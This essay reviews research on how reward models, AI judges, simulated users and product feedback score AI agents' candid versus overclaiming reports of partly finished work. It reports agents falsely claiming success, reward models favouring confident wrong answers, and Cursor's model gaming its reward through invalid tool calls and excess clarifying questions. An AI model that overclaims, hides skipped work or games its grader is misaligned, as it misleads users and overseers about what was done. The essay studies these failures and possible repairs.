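Chicago Booth Review's *Why Uncertain Advice Might Be Better Than Overconfidence* (2020) reports that participants gave lower ratings to advisors who began with "I am not sure, but I think". Participants rated advice that gave the odds, such as "There is a 57 percent chance that the Chicago Cubs will win", or a range for the total score at least as highly as a flat prediction. The exception was "probably", which they liked less than a flat prediction.

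Participants who had to choose between two advisors showed an even clearer preference for the one who gave approximate odds. In one comparison quoted in a blog post, *Decision-makers don't dislike uncertain advice* (2022), 82.4% of participants chose the second advisor when that advisor gave approximate odds and the first gave a flat prediction. Only 16.2% chose the second advisor when that advisor gave the flat prediction. In later experiments, Gaertig and Simmons (2023) let people use either an advisor's numerical forecast or their own. In all but one study, people were at least somewhat more likely to use the advisor's forecast when it came with a confidence interval, a range that probably contains the true figure.

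"I reviewed 31 of the 40 files" is much like "a 57 percent chance", because in both the speaker sounds sure and says exactly how much they know. "I'm not sure I covered everything" is closer to the opening that people disliked. An agent might therefore avoid some of the penalty for candor by giving a count and naming the folder it skipped.

Nobody can know the result of a game before it ends, so a listener can tell that a flat prediction claims too much, but an agent can easily find out what is in nine files by opening them. Rude (2023) predicts that experts who give ranges will seem less credible than those who give single figures when the answer is knowable, but more credible when it depends on chance. A user who reads about the nine files may also wonder why the agent didn't open them. The advisors in the sports studies had not left part of a job undone, so their good ratings don't show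 how people would react to one who had.

### When the confident source turns out to be wrong

Participants rated the advice before the game had ended. In other experiments, people judged a source again after learning how well it had performed. In *Calibration trumps confidence as a basis for witness credibility* (2007), Tenney, MacCoun and colleagues had participants judge two witnesses to a car accident, one more confident than the other. According to The Psychologist, participants first found the confident witness more credible, but they found the less confident witness more credible after learning that both had been wrong about what they were doing earlier that day.

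MacCoun, Spellman and Tenney explain such reversals through calibration, which is how well a source's confidence matches its accuracy. When people know nothing else about a source, they treat confidence as a sign of accuracy. Once they have evidence of the source's calibration, they rely on that instead.

*Is Overconfidence a Social Liability?* (Tenney, Meikle and colleagues, 2019) describes an experiment with job applicants that is closer to the case of the 40 files. People at first preferred overconfident applicants to equally skilled but more modest ones, then passed them over after learning that they had exaggerated a crucial skill. This resembles a matched pair of reports that make different claims about equal ability.

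The low scores for refusals and hedges are therefore compatible with the evidence that confidence loses its appeal after an error, because the participants who rated refusals had no feedback showing which confident answers were false. They were like someone who has heard the two witnesses but doesn't yet know about the mistake. The sports studies show that people can favor honest uncertainty even without such feedback, if they can see for themselves that nobody could be certain, but an agent's claim to have read 40 files gives people no similar reason to doubt it.

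Zhou and colleagues studied the effect of feedback in a trivia game with an AI assistant called Marvin. Players saw a question about an obscure capital city and chose whether to rely on Marvin or look up the answer later. They gained a point for relying on a correct answer, lost a point for relying on a wrong one, and scored zero for looking it up. In a version without feedback, 25 players saw only the start of Marvin's answer. They relied on Marvin about 90% of the time when the opening was plain or emphatic and about 10% of the time when it was hedged.

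Other groups of 25 learned after each question whether they had made the right choice. When Marvin was emphatic only about correct answers and hedged only wrong ones, players came to rely on 99% of the emphatic answers and about 1% of the hedged ones after about 20 questions. In another group, Marvin was emphatic about five wrong answers among the first 20. These players made the right choice 76% of the time during that stage and only 86% afterwards, although Marvin made no further misleading claims. In a group where Marvin instead hedged five correct answers early on, players made the right choice 66% of the time at first but 98% afterwards.

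The game measured how much people relied on the assistant, not how satisfied they were with it, and the assistant's hedges were unusually informative. Still, the results suggest that an agent's admissions become more useful to people who can check them repeatedly, and that a few confident mistakes can cause a lasting drop in reliance. A rater who scores a single report doesn't get that repeated feedback.

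Misleading reports may not all be penalized equally when people discover they were wrong. In experiments by Tenney and colleagues, participants compared a confident person with a cautious one, then learned how both had performed. Overconfident people who had expressed their confidence in words lost their advantage and were viewed less favorably than the cautious ones. Those who had shown it only through tone of voice or posture kept their advantage, unless the behavior was clearly linked to a claim that could be proved false. The researchers attribute this to plausible deniability, since a person who never said they were sure can deny having been overconfident.

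An agent that wrote "I reviewed all 40 files" can't plausibly deny the claim once the user finds nine files it never opened. If its report never said how many files it read, it could deny having claimed to read them all. If deniability works in written reports as it does with posture and tone of voice, users who discover missing work would punish overclaims more than omissions. Training on their reactions could then teach an agent to stop making false statements but still not mention what it skipped. That is a large extrapolation, though Tenney and colleagues note that indirect wording can provide deniability too. A user who had asked for all 40 files might also consider silence about nine of them just as dishonest.

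## How reward models and AI judges score admissions of limits

Reward models and AI judges can penalize an admission more consistently than people do.

### From a slight preference to a rule

In *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (2025), Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues examined 2,500 comparisons from the data behind several open reward models. When only one of two responses used technical jargon, annotators chose that one 54.4% of the time. Under the Bradley-Terry formula, that rate corresponds to a score difference of about 0.18. A reward model that learned this difference would add 0.18 to every response with jargon. If two responses were otherwise equal, it would always rank the one with jargon higher, even though annotators chose the one with jargon only slightly more than half the time.

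Training can then make the agent's behavior almost as one-sided. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, analyze RLHF with the usual penalty for drifting from the starting model. In the ideal case, the trained model produces response y to request x with probability

> π(y | x) ∝ π₀(y | x) × e^(β × r(x, y))

Here π₀ is the starting model, r is the reward, and β is the weight on reward relative to the penalty. If two reports differ in reward by δ, training multiplies the odds of the higher-scoring one by e^(βδ). Suppose an agent starts out equally likely to write a candid report or an overclaim, and the overclaim scores 0.18 higher. After training, it would choose the overclaim 54% of the time if β is 1, 86% if β is 10 and 97% if β is 20. If the agent never wrote overclaims before training, there would be none for training to amplify.

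The same formula would amplify a slight preference for candor. Shapira and colleagues studied agreement with users' false beliefs, not reports of work. They found that reward models scored agreement above correction on roughly 30–40% of prompts. When the researchers picked the highest-scoring response from larger sets of candidates, agreement became more common on those prompts and less common on the rest.

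Reward models may exaggerate what annotators liked. Bharadwaj and colleagues wrote pairs of responses that differed mainly in length, list formatting, jargon, flattery or vagueness. On average, these features correlated slightly negatively with people's choices (−0.12) but positively with a reward model's (+0.36). A plausible reason is that jargon is easier to recognize than correctness, which takes knowledge of the subject to judge. Hedges are as easy to recognize as jargon, but the study did not test them.

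Bharadwaj and colleagues did test vagueness, which resembles an omission. On questions about language-processing research, reward models disagreed with the majority of human judges on more than half of the pairs that compared a specific answer with one making many broad claims. The models favored the broad claims much more often than people did. The researchers suggest that annotators may penalize vague statements less because such statements are harder to prove false. For the same reason, a report that the agent "reviewed the payments service, including login, refunds and card storage" could score higher than a report that it reviewed 31 of 40 files.

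### The same answer with and without confidence

In *Taming Overconfidence in LLMs*, Leng, Huang and colleagues (2024) tested whether reward models respond to stated confidence even when the answer stays the same. They made two copies of each response from a standard benchmark, adding a random confidence score of 0–3 out of 10 to one and 7–10 to the other. The reward models consistently scored the high-confidence copy higher, whether the benchmark marked the response as better or worse. Language models also stated high confidence more often after RLHF than before it. This fits the preliminary evidence from Hosking and colleagues that RLHF may make models disproportionately assertive.

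One of Leng and colleagues' remedies retrains the reward model to prefer high confidence on chosen responses and low confidence on rejected ones. Another adjusts the reward during RLHF:

> adjusted reward = r + 2 × (r − r̄) × (s − 0.5)

Here r is the score without the confidence statement, r̄ is a running average of such scores, and s is the stated confidence from 0 to 1. A response that scores 1 point above average gains 0.8 if it states 90% confidence and loses 0.8 if it states 10%. A below-average response gains by stating low confidence. Both methods made the models' stated confidence more accurate without a general loss of correct answers.

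Neither method would necessarily help with the 40 files, because both rely on the existing scores or choices to identify good responses. If raters chose the overclaim because they believed it, the retrained reward model would learn to reward a confident but false report.

Two years later, Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026), in *One Bias After Another*, found a similar bias in newer reward models. They tested five, including the one that led the RewardBench 2 leaderboard at the time, on questions about mathematics, general knowledge and reasoning. Each answer came in a plain version ("The answer is...") and a hedged one ("I'm not entirely sure, but I think the answer is..."). They argue that a reward model able to answer the question should score the four possibilities in this order:

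> correct ≥ correct but hedged ≥ wrong but hedged ≥ wrong

A hedge costs a correct answer a little because it makes the answer less useful, but it should help a wrong answer because it warns the reader. All five reward models instead preferred plain wrong answers to hedged wrong ones overall. The ranges below cover four sets of questions:

| Reward model | How often it preferred the hedged wrong answer to the plain wrong one | Fall in accuracy when the correct answer was hedged |
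|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa | 27–39% | 9.4 points |
| Skywork-Qwen-0.6B | 2–10% | 30.6 points |
| Skywork-Qwen-8B | 3–24% | 23.1 points |
| AllenAI-Llama-8B | 6–63% | 22.6 points |
| Skywork-Llama-8B | 1–10% | 27.1 points |

The only exception is the 63% from AllenAI-Llama-8B on one set of questions. Accuracy, meaning how often a model scored the correct answer above a wrong one, fell by an average of 22.6 percentage points when the correct answer was hedged. DeBERTa's accuracy fell least, but this older model was often close to chance, so it had less accuracy to lose. Skywork-Llama-8B, the leaderboard's top model, scored a hedged correct answer above an unhedged wrong one in only 26.5% of comparisons on school mathematics.

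Not knowing the answers can't fully explain the reward models' fall in accuracy, even though a model that doesn't know an answer could reasonably treat a hedge as a sign of error. These models had ranked many of the same correct answers first when they were plain. Zhou and colleagues' older reward model also scored hedged answers far below plain ones, so the problem has persisted through several years of improvement in reward models.

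### Removing the hedge from the score

Fein and colleagues' repair changes the reward model's activations, the numbers it computes internally while reading a response. Just before producing a score, the model represents the request and response as a long list of numbers, h. The researchers collect these lists for hedged and plain versions of the same answers and subtract the plain average from the hedged average. Scaled to length 1, the difference is a direction p that represents hedging. They then remove that direction from every new response:

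> h′ = h − α × (p · h) × p

The product p · h measures how far the activations point in the hedging direction, and α sets how much of that component to remove. For hedges, α is 1, which removes all of it. The model's output layer scores h′ instead of h, so the repair needs no retraining.

An invented reward model with only two activations shows the effect. The first is higher for correct answers, the second is higher for hedged ones, and the score is the first minus twice the second. The repair sets the second to zero:

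| Answer | Activations | Score before | Score after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | (3, −1) | 5 | 3 |
| Correct but hedged | (3, 1) | 1 | 3 |
| Wrong but hedged | (1, 1) | −1 | 1 |
| Wrong | (1, −1) | 3 | 1 |

Before the repair, the plain wrong answer beats the hedged correct one by 3 to 1. Afterward, only correctness matters.

The actual results were close to this. After the repair, no model lost as much as 2 points of accuracy on average when a correct answer was hedged, and two became slightly more accurate. The repaired models still responded to hedges in some useful ways. They tended to prefer the plain version of the correct answer when they could identify it, and the hedged version when they couldn't. Average accuracy on RewardBench 2, which covers a much wider range of requests, stayed at 70.1%. GPT-5.1 also compared the responses in 257 pairs from that benchmark on which the repair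 had reversed a model's preference, and rated the newly preferred responses as more uncertain (3.29 out of 10, against 2.40 for the previously preferred ones).

The method worked less reliably on explicit labels of low, medium or high confidence. Removing the confidence directions completely made Skywork-Qwen-8B's preferred labels a better guide to whether it could answer correctly, but made Skywork-Llama-8B's worse. The method also failed to fix sycophancy. On questions that the reward models could answer correctly, they favored agreement with a user's wrong suggestion between 24% and 63% of the time, but removing an agreement direction generally reduced agreement with correct suggestions too. The researchers also found no simple fix for the models' tendency to favor the writing styles of particular language models.

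A developer could try the same repair on agents' reports by finding and removing the direction that separates candid reports from overclaims about identical work. That direction might be as hard to remove as sycophancy, because a statement that nine files remain unopened is also real evidence of incomplete work. Removing it could leave the reward model less able to tell a review of 31 files from a review of 40. Even a perfect repair would only make the candid report and the overclaim score equally, as in the invented example, which would not give the agent a reason to choose the candid one. Fein and colleagues did not train a model with the hedging repair, so its effect on behavior is unknown.

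### Judges that dislike a hedge

An AI judge can score candid reports unfairly in several ways. It may mark down "I may have missed some files" for sounding unsure. It may deduct points for nine unread files when a report lists them, but not when a report leaves them out. Or it may accept a claim to have read all 40 files when the transcript it was given shows only 31. Researchers have measured judges' reaction to tone in question answering and their failure to catch false claims in agents' work. The evidence on disclosed and hidden gaps comes from agents that failed their tasks outright, so it applies less directly to partly completed work.

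Lee and colleagues (2024), in *Are LLM-Judges Robust to Expressions of Uncertainty?*, isolated the effect of tone by giving judges a question, a reference answer and a response, and asking only whether the response was correct. Because the judges had the reference answer, they had no need to treat a hedge as evidence that the response was wrong. Yet when hedges were added to correct responses by GPT-4, the share that GPT-4o accepted fell from 92.7% to 73.7%, and the share that Llama 3 8B accepted fell from 95.0% to 47.8%. GPT-4 Turbo accepted slightly more responses when they were hedged.

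Hedges had almost no effect on people given the same kind of task. Their accuracy was 87.3% without hedges and 87.0% with them, based on 100 responses per condition and three annotators for each. Raters may still be less satisfied with a hedged answer, as earlier studies found, but these annotators could judge its correctness separately. An AI judge can therefore penalize hedging when people answering the same question would not.

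Hedges can also reverse a comparison between models. With Llama 3 70B as the judge, GPT-4o beat the weaker GPT-3.5 in 58.6% of comparisons. After Lee and colleagues added hedges to GPT-4o's responses, it won only 22.8%. Changing the judges' prompts reduced their bias against hedges but didn't eliminate it. Larger judges were generally less affected, so today's models may do better than the judges tested, which date from 2024 or earlier. Even a judge with no bias against hedges can discourage candor if its instructions give no credit for "I don't know".

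### Admitted failures and hidden ones

*From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* (Advani, 2026) studied agents that handled simulated customer-service requests, such as changing a flight or refunding an order. A program checked whether the company's database ended up in the right state. Of 1,730 failed runs, 616 ended with the agent falsely claiming success, such as telling a customer that a refund had gone through, and 753 ended with the agent admitting that it could not finish or handing the request over to a person. The rest were ambiguous.

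Five AI judges then estimated whether the agent had completed the task in a sample of these runs. Advani compared their scores for runs in which the agent falsely claimed success with those in which it admitted failure. Both kinds of run had failed, so an ideal judge would rate each as the more likely failure about half of the time. The judges usually gave the worse score to the agent that admitted failure, and rated the false claim as the more likely failure in only 18–30% of pairs.

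Advani attributes this to the confident language in the agents' closing messages. That can't be the whole explanation, because the 18–30% range includes tests in which the judges did not see the closing message and tests in which they saw nothing the agent had written. Agents that admit failure may also do less, or transfer the customer to a person, and a judge could notice this in the record of actions.

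To isolate the effect of the closing message, Advani rewrote honest messages to confidently claim completion. In this preliminary test, which is close to a matched-pair comparison, the rewriting changed the verdict in roughly 20–25% of cases, for both the judges and some simpler automatic detectors. If all the changes were in the agent's favor, about one in four or five failed runs would pass because of a false closing message.

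That figure is hard to apply to partial completion. A judge might give partial credit for 31 reviewed files, which it wouldn't do for a refund that never went through, and that credit would reduce the advantage of lying. But the judge might also be more likely to accept a false claim to have finished, because the transcript contains so much real work.

### Claims that the judge could have checked

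Advani also tested whether the judges could tell false claims of success from true ones. He measured this with AUROC, the chance that a judge rates a randomly chosen false success as more likely to have failed than a randomly chosen true one. A score of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect. The best result, from Claude Sonnet 4.5, was 0.64. Judges did no better when told to go through the run turn by turn, or when given the full task specification, which the agent had not seen.

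A simple classifier trained on word patterns scored about 0.83 on unseen tasks. When each method could flag 10% of runs for human review, the classifier found 72% of the false successes and Claude Sonnet 4.5 found 13%. The transcripts therefore contained evidence of false success, at least as a statistical pattern. Some of the judges' mistakes may have been more excusable than they appear, because Advani labeled a run a false success if the task failed and the agent used a phrase such as "has been processed". An agent could have truthfully reported one action and failed because of another. In a manual check, though, people agreed with 92% of these labels.

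In a second set of tasks, involving personal apps such as email and music, agents recorded success or failure in a database and wrote no closing message. The judges saw only the agents' sequence of actions, and their best AUROC for telling false successes from admitted failures was 0.54. When the judges were told that reading data alone cannot complete a task that requires a change, GPT-4o improved but Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Llama 3.3 70B got worse. Advani concludes that the judges mistook a long, complex series of actions for progress.

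Judges can do much better when the error is easier to locate. In *trajectory-judge*, Mohammadi (2026) inserted single faults into correct runs of a scripted support desk. Some of the faults left the final reply unchanged. A judge that saw only the request and the reply flagged 34–76% of these runs, depending on the type of fault. It flagged the matching correct runs at the same rate because their text was identical, so it wasn't detecting the faults. When told to check each step, the same model flagged every one of these faults and none of the 100 correct runs.

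Mohammadi recommends subtracting the rate at which a judge flags correct runs from the rate at which it flags faulty copies of them. For file reviews, a developer could take runs that opened all 40 files, delete nine of the file openings from each transcript and leave the report unchanged. If a judge flags 60% of both the altered runs and the originals, it is flagging the claim "I reviewed all 40 files" whether or not the transcript supports it. If it flags 60% of the altered runs but only 5% of the originals, it is comparing the claim with the transcript.

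The contrast with Advani's results suggests that access to the steps is necessary but not always enough. Mohammadi's scripted runs each contained one known fault, while Advani's agents failed in unscripted ways over whole conversations. Smyth and colleagues gave their judge a list of the files that had reached the agent, so it only had to decide whether the report disclosed the missing ones, a much smaller task than searching a long transcript for something that never happened.

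## How users rate agents' reports, and how products train on those ratings

By using an agent's work, users can learn things about it that paid raters and AI judges usually can't, including that the agent's report was false. But products often record a user's reaction before the user learns this, so the reaction may depend more on the report than on the work.

### Ratings before and after users check the work

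In *PersonaCUABench*, Li, Cao and colleagues (2026) had simulated users rate the same agent runs before and after seeing what the agent had changed. They gave nine models 74 web browser tasks, 36 of which required an action, such as ordering food or sending an email, on a working copy of a real website. Another language model, GPT-5.6-terra, played 44 invented users, from retired people to managers on a deadline. It wrote each request in that user's words and answered the agent's questions. When the agent finished, the simulated user read the final reply, rated its own satisfaction from 1 to 5 and judged whether the agent had done what it asked. For action tasks, it then saw what had changed on the website and rated the run again.

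For these personas, 800 action runs failed an automated check of the website's final state. The simulated users judged 56% of these failed runs complete after reading the reply and 27% after seeing what had happened on the site. Their average satisfaction fell from 3.55 to 2.39.

The replies had not misled all of the 56%. Some personas had asked for a draft, or for a chance to review before the agent sent anything. An agent that stopped there had done what the user wanted, although the program scored the run as a failure. Li and colleagues separated these runs in a closer analysis of 343 failures, all on tasks that the same model had completed when it received the original, plainly worded instruction. They also identified which of the other replies misreported the outcome:

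| Failed runs | Number | Satisfaction on reading the reply | Judged done | Satisfaction after seeing the site | Judged done |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent stopped because the user had asked it to | 138 | 3.69 | 62% | 1.86 | 7% |
| Other failures with a misleading reply | 75 | 3.47 | 55% | 2.63 | 33% |
| Other failures with an accurate reply | 130 | 3.13 | 41% | 2.31 | 24% |

Simulated users were more satisfied with misleading replies than with accurate ones (3.47 against 3.13), as one would expect if users reward overclaims. But the gap was almost as large after they had seen the site (2.63 against 2.31). If the misleading replies had raised satisfaction only by hiding the failure, seeing the site should have closed the gap, or reversed it if the users minded being misled. Perhaps the agents that misreported had also done more of the task, which would have pleased the users both before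 and after they saw the site. Or perhaps the users went on believing the reply, since they still judged a third of these failures done. We can't tell these explanations apart from the data, because the runs differed in more than their replies.

The simulated users' satisfaction fell by 0.84 points when they saw the site after a misleading reply and by 0.82 after an accurate one, so they seem to have deducted almost nothing for the false statement. That would put d, the penalty for a caught overclaim in the 40-file formula, close to zero, and a candid report would then never score higher than one that overclaimed, no matter how often users checked.

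However, accurate replies in this study were not always candid. When an agent failed but replied accurately, the simulated users still judged the task done 41% of the time, so many of those replies can't have made the failure clear, and some may have omitted it. Comparing overclaims with plain admissions of failure could have produced a larger gap, or a gap in the other direction.

Satisfaction was highest of the three groups in the runs where the agent stopped on request, even though the agent reported that it had sent nothing. Admitting that a step remains doesn't seem to lower satisfaction much when the user wanted the agent to leave it. This differs from a case where the user asks for a review of 40 files and the agent stops at 31 without being asked to.

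It's also uncertain how well the simulated ratings represent people. Two human annotators rated 990 of the runs from the records. They matched the simulated user's rating exactly only about 37% of the time, though they came within a point of it nearly 80% of the time. After they saw what had changed on the site, that second figure fell to 65%. GPT-5.6-terra rated the runs and also labeled the replies as accurate or misleading, so a mistake about what had happened in a run could have affected both the rating and the label and created part of the correlation.

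Real people can misjudge unfinished work too. Bodhwani, Tran and Wei (2026), in *GAUGE*, asked three people to rate 150 conversations in which agents helped simulated customers of a shop or an airline. The raters didn't know whether the agent had completed the customer's task. They gave 40 conversations at least 5 out of 7 for satisfaction, and the agent had failed in 23 of those (57.5%). The failure rate across all 150 was almost the same, at 57.3%, so high ratings did not predict success.

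One of the agents could take only six steps before the software cut it off, and it never completed a task. Its satisfaction ratings averaged 4.64, while a version of the same agent that completed 68% of its tasks averaged 3.24. These averages probably rest on about a dozen conversations each, so the exact difference means little. The cut-off agent never reached the point of writing a final report, false or otherwise, but each of its messages read as helpful. People can therefore overrate unfinished work even without a false claim about it. The study doesn't show whether admitting the work was unfinished would have lowered the ratings.

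No published experiment appears to have shown real users the same partly finished agent work, giving some a candid report and others one that overclaimed. Nahar and colleagues varied what real people read, but they tested refusals in question answering. Advani rewrote agents' closing messages, but tested the effect on AI judges and other detectors.

### What a false report costs the user later

Yang and colleagues measured what happens when users do find out. They collected real coding sessions in which a user challenged something in the agent's report and the agent admitted that it was wrong or unsupported, then traced the rest of the conversation about that problem:

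| Follow-up per case | Average | Median | Exceeded in about one case in ten |
|---|---|---|---|
| User turns | 4.3 | 3 | 9 |
| Tool calls by the agent | 35 | 19 | 86 |
| Recorded time, in minutes | 12.71 | 5.57 | 32.31 |

The 12.71 minutes cover only the time the agent spent responding and running tools. Users also spent time reading the output, testing the software and writing their next message, so the user may have lost much more time.

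In one case, the agent merged some changes, passed 225 tests, pushed the result and reported "Done." The user noticed that the pull request (the proposed change that the project's maintainers would review) still showed conflicts. The agent inspected it and pushed again, which had no effect. It eventually discovered that it had been pushing to the main repository, while the pull request took its code from a contributor's separate copy. The tests had passed and the first push had gone through, but the changes had never reached the pull request.

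Users expressed dissatisfaction in 40.28% of their messages in these cases, compared with 17.90% in other sessions. Their dissatisfaction continued after the first complaint, as the figure was still 30.71% without those opening challenges.

These numbers don't isolate the effect of dishonesty. The software was often still broken, which would annoy a user whatever the agent had reported, and Yang and colleagues did not match the comparison messages on whether the software worked. Some of the extra turns would also have followed an honest report, because a user who learns that nine files remain unread still has to ask for them and wait. A false report adds the time spent discovering the problem and working out what the agent had done, plus any damage from acting on the report in the meantime, but no one has measured these separately.

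The sample also contains only problems that a user noticed and the agent then admitted. Yang and colleagues annotated 435 work reports sampled without regard to complaints and found at least one false or unsupported claim in 37.24% of them. That figure includes wrong counts and mistaken technical explanations as well as overclaims. The study did not measure how many of these claims the users caught.

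Users expect to miss many of an agent's serious failures. For *Babysitting AI Agents*, 73 experienced users read short scenarios covering 23 ways an agent can fail someone who delegates work to it. Each participant rated five of these for seriousness and ease of noticing. Participants generally thought the more serious kinds of failure would be harder to notice (a correlation of −0.61 between seriousness and ease of noticing). The failures they rated as both serious and hard to notice included reporting actions that the agent never took.

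Participants rated handing back a task before finishing it 2.35 out of 5 for seriousness, significantly lower than the other failures. When people know what happened, they seem to mind an early stop less than a false account of the work. This is encouraging for candor, but the scenarios weren't matched pairs, and an agent that stops early doesn't necessarily admit it. Only 14 to 17 people rated each kind of failure, and they estimated how noticeable it would be rather than trying to detect it.

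A survey that simply asks users what went wrong will probably also miss failures they would recognize if someone described them. When the researchers first asked participants to describe a time an agent had let them down, only 36 of the 73 gave a specific example that counted as a delegation failure. After reading the scenarios, participants recognized many more, and the failures they had recalled unprompted were unrelated to those they had experienced most often.

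### What product signals would record

Most products don't wait for a considered judgment. They record clicks, edits and messages. To see how these might treat candor, suppose that a user asks an agent to replace an outdated function in 40 files. It makes correct changes in 31 and doesn't touch the other nine. Nobody appears to have measured how product signals respond when an agent discloses this, so the entries below are inferences:

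| Signal | After a candid report | After an overclaim the user hasn't discovered |
|---|---|---|
| Thumbs | Up for the finished work, or down for the missing files | Up, or no click |
| Accepted edits | The user accepts 31 files, or waits for the rest | The user accepts 31 files |
| Edits that persist | 31 files | 31 files |
| Dissatisfied follow-up | Possible, if the user is annoyed that the agent stopped | Unlikely |
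| Return visit | Likely soon, to finish the job | Likely whenever the user has new work |

Of the kinds of user feedback, thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings probably favor overclaiming the most. OpenAI considers a thumbs-down useful because it usually means something went wrong. But while the reply is still in front of them, users learn that work is missing only if the agent admits it. Someone who discovers an overclaim later may never go back to the conversation to change their rating.

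Some evidence on accepted edits comes from real projects. *Analyzing Message-Code Inconsistency in AI Coding Agent-Authored Pull Requests* (Gong, Pinna and colleagues, 2026) examined 23,247 pull requests written by five coding agents. A program flagged those that showed signs of a mismatch between description and code, such as mentioning tests when no test files had changed. Maintainers accepted 28.3% of the flagged pull requests and 80.0% of the others. When the researchers classified 432 mismatches by hand, the most common kind (45.4%) was a description that claimed changes the agent had not made.

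Much of this apparently heavy penalty for overclaiming comes from one agent, GitHub Copilot, which wrote 234 of the 406 flagged pull requests. Maintainers accepted only 3.4% of those. For the other four agents combined, they accepted about 62% of flagged pull requests and 82% of unflagged ones. Gong and colleagues advise reviewers to watch for empty changes and work-in-progress labels, so some flagged pull requests may have been obvious drafts that maintainers would have rejected however the agent described them. The link between mismatches and rejection remained after the researchers adjusted for the agent, task type and size of the change, but they caution that an observational study can't show that the description caused the rejection.

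The result probably applies best to overclaims that are easy to check. A maintainer sees the description beside the changed code and can notice that a promised test is missing. An agent asked to review 40 files may change nothing, so there is no code to compare with its report. Even for the other four agents, maintainers accepted most of the flagged changes. The study can't show how many of those contained a false claim that everyone missed.

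Edits that persist are a better sign of quality than edits a user accepts immediately, because people tend to remove bad code once they run it. They are a poor sign of completeness, because an edit the agent never made can't be removed. If the 31 changes are sound, they will probably stay in the codebase after either report, and the nine missing changes won't lower the score. A company could partly fix this by dividing the number of surviving edits by the number of files the user asked the agent to change, but many requests don't specify a number.

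Dissatisfied follow-ups can punish the overclaim, as long as the user discovers it in time. Yang and colleagues' data allow a rough estimate of how often that would have to happen. About 74% of the messages in which users first challenged a false report expressed dissatisfaction, compared with 17.9% of ordinary messages. Suppose that 30% of candid reports of unfinished work drew a dissatisfied reply, which is an invented figure, and that users who hadn't discovered an overclaim replied as they would to anything else. If users discover a share q of overclaims, the two kinds of report draw equal dissatisfaction when

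> 0.179 + q × (0.74 − 0.179) = 0.30

This gives a q of about 22%. If users discovered a smaller share of overclaims than that while the company was still collecting feedback, training on this signal would favor overclaiming. If only 20% of candid reports drew a dissatisfied reply, the threshold would fall to about 4%. A company could therefore improve the signal considerably by ensuring that its software doesn't classify follow-up requests like "now do the other nine" as complaints.

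Return visits are the hardest signal to predict. A user who receives the candid report has a reason to come back today, and a crude measure could credit the agent for this, or even reward it for leaving work unfinished. A user who discovers an overclaim may also come back today, to complain. Over months, people might abandon an agent whose reports they can't trust, but the available evidence is about intentions. The three raters in Bodhwani and colleagues' study scored how willing they would be to use each agent again, and the agent had failed in 61.7% of the conversations they rated highly on this question. In *Babysitting AI Agents*, people who had experienced a failure were more willing to keep delegating than those who had only imagined one. But all the participants already used agents, so the study would have missed anyone who had given up after a bad experience.

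### Cursor's coding agent

Cursor has published an unusually direct account of training on such signals. Jackson and colleagues explain that the company usually trains Composer, its coding model, in simulated programming environments. These can reproduce a computer very closely, but users are much harder to simulate, so Cursor also began training on real users' reactions. It runs tests to catch any serious decline before releasing each retrained version.

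Cursor gave different users different versions of Composer 1.5 in an A/B test. Agent edits that persisted in the codebase rose by 2.28%, dissatisfied follow-ups fell by 3.13%, and response delays fell by 10.3%. Jackson and colleagues don't give the underlying rates, so it's hard to tell how many users noticed a difference. The first two results suggest that the code got better, since users kept more of it and complained less. Neither result would reveal an increase in missing work that users hadn't discovered.

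Composer also learned to avoid bad scores during training. The model works by calling tools, for example to read a file or run a command, and Cursor at first discarded any example with an invalid call. Composer learned to make invalid calls on tasks it was likely to fail, so those examples were discarded and it received no penalty. Cursor fixed this by keeping the examples with invalid calls and scoring them as failures.

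Composer also learned a less obvious way to avoid penalties, which was to ask the user a clarifying question when an edit looked risky. Part of the reward depended on the edits it made, so it could lose points for bad code but not for code it hadn't written. Cursor does want the model to ask questions when a request is ambiguous, but the reward didn't specify when it should stop asking and start editing. The share of responses with edits would have kept falling steeply if Cursor hadn't noticed the trend and changed the reward.

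In both cases, the model avoided a penalty by leaving the grader nothing to penalize. An agent that quietly skips nine difficult files could benefit in the same way. But the clarifying questions show that product signals can also reward an agent for holding back instead of sounding finished. If a company excused any gap that an agent disclosed, the agent might learn to skip hard files and admit it every time, so the user would get honest reports but less and less work.

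Cursor could see the excess questions because edits are easy to count. To see a rise in overclaims, it would have had to compare the agent's reports with its transcripts. Jackson and colleagues don't describe such a comparison, and they didn't measure whether Composer disclosed skipped work before or after the training. Their account shows how readily a model learns from user behavior, but not whether Composer became more or less candid. Experiments that train models on simulated user feedback can test that more directly.

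The balance may change as agents take on longer jobs. Cursor expects users to respond every few hours instead of within an hour, and to judge a complete result instead of a single edit. Jackson and colleagues think this feedback will be less frequent but clearer. It should be clearer if users test the result. But if they mostly read the final report, a longer job gives the agent more opportunities to leave something out, and the user will have seen less of the work.

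### The withdrawn GPT-4o update

OpenAI's April 2025 update to GPT-4o is the best-documented case of user approval misleading a company. OpenAI trains its chat models on several rewards, which measure, among other things, whether answers are correct, helpful and safe, and whether users like them. The update added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks, along with changes meant to make better use of more recent data and of the model's memory of past conversations. Each change had seemed beneficial when OpenAI assessed it separately.

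OpenAI believes these changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had been keeping flattery in check. It describes this as an early assessment and does not blame the thumbs data alone. It concludes that user feedback can sometimes favor more agreeable responses and so probably amplified the problem. Memory also made the flattery worse in some cases. OpenAI did not report training the same model without the thumbs reward, which would have shown how much difference that reward made.

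OpenAI's pre-release tests did not catch the change. Its standard evaluations generally looked good, but none of the evaluations it used to approve releases measured sycophancy. It then ran an A/B test with a small number of users and looked at their thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, choices between pairs of responses, and patterns of use. These results were also positive, and OpenAI gave them more weight than some expert testers' misgivings.

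Users' thumbs ratings had thus helped both to train the model and to approve it. If users click thumbs-up on flattery, a model trained on those clicks will tend to do well in a test that counts them. Similarly, if users prefer a coding agent's reports when they claim full completion, and don't discover the gaps during the test, both the reward and the A/B result will favor the agent that overclaims. An independent check would need information that the clicks don't contain, such as whether the reports match the transcripts.

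OpenAI completed the release on a Friday, and by Sunday early use and feedback had shown that the model was behaving badly. That night the company changed the model's standing instructions to reduce the harm. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. The public could discover the flattery relatively easily because it was visible in the replies. Missing work is harder to notice because it can look exactly like finished work until someone checks.

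The episode is limited evidence about agents because it concerned flattery and agreement in conversation, and OpenAI did not measure whether the model disclosed work it had skipped.

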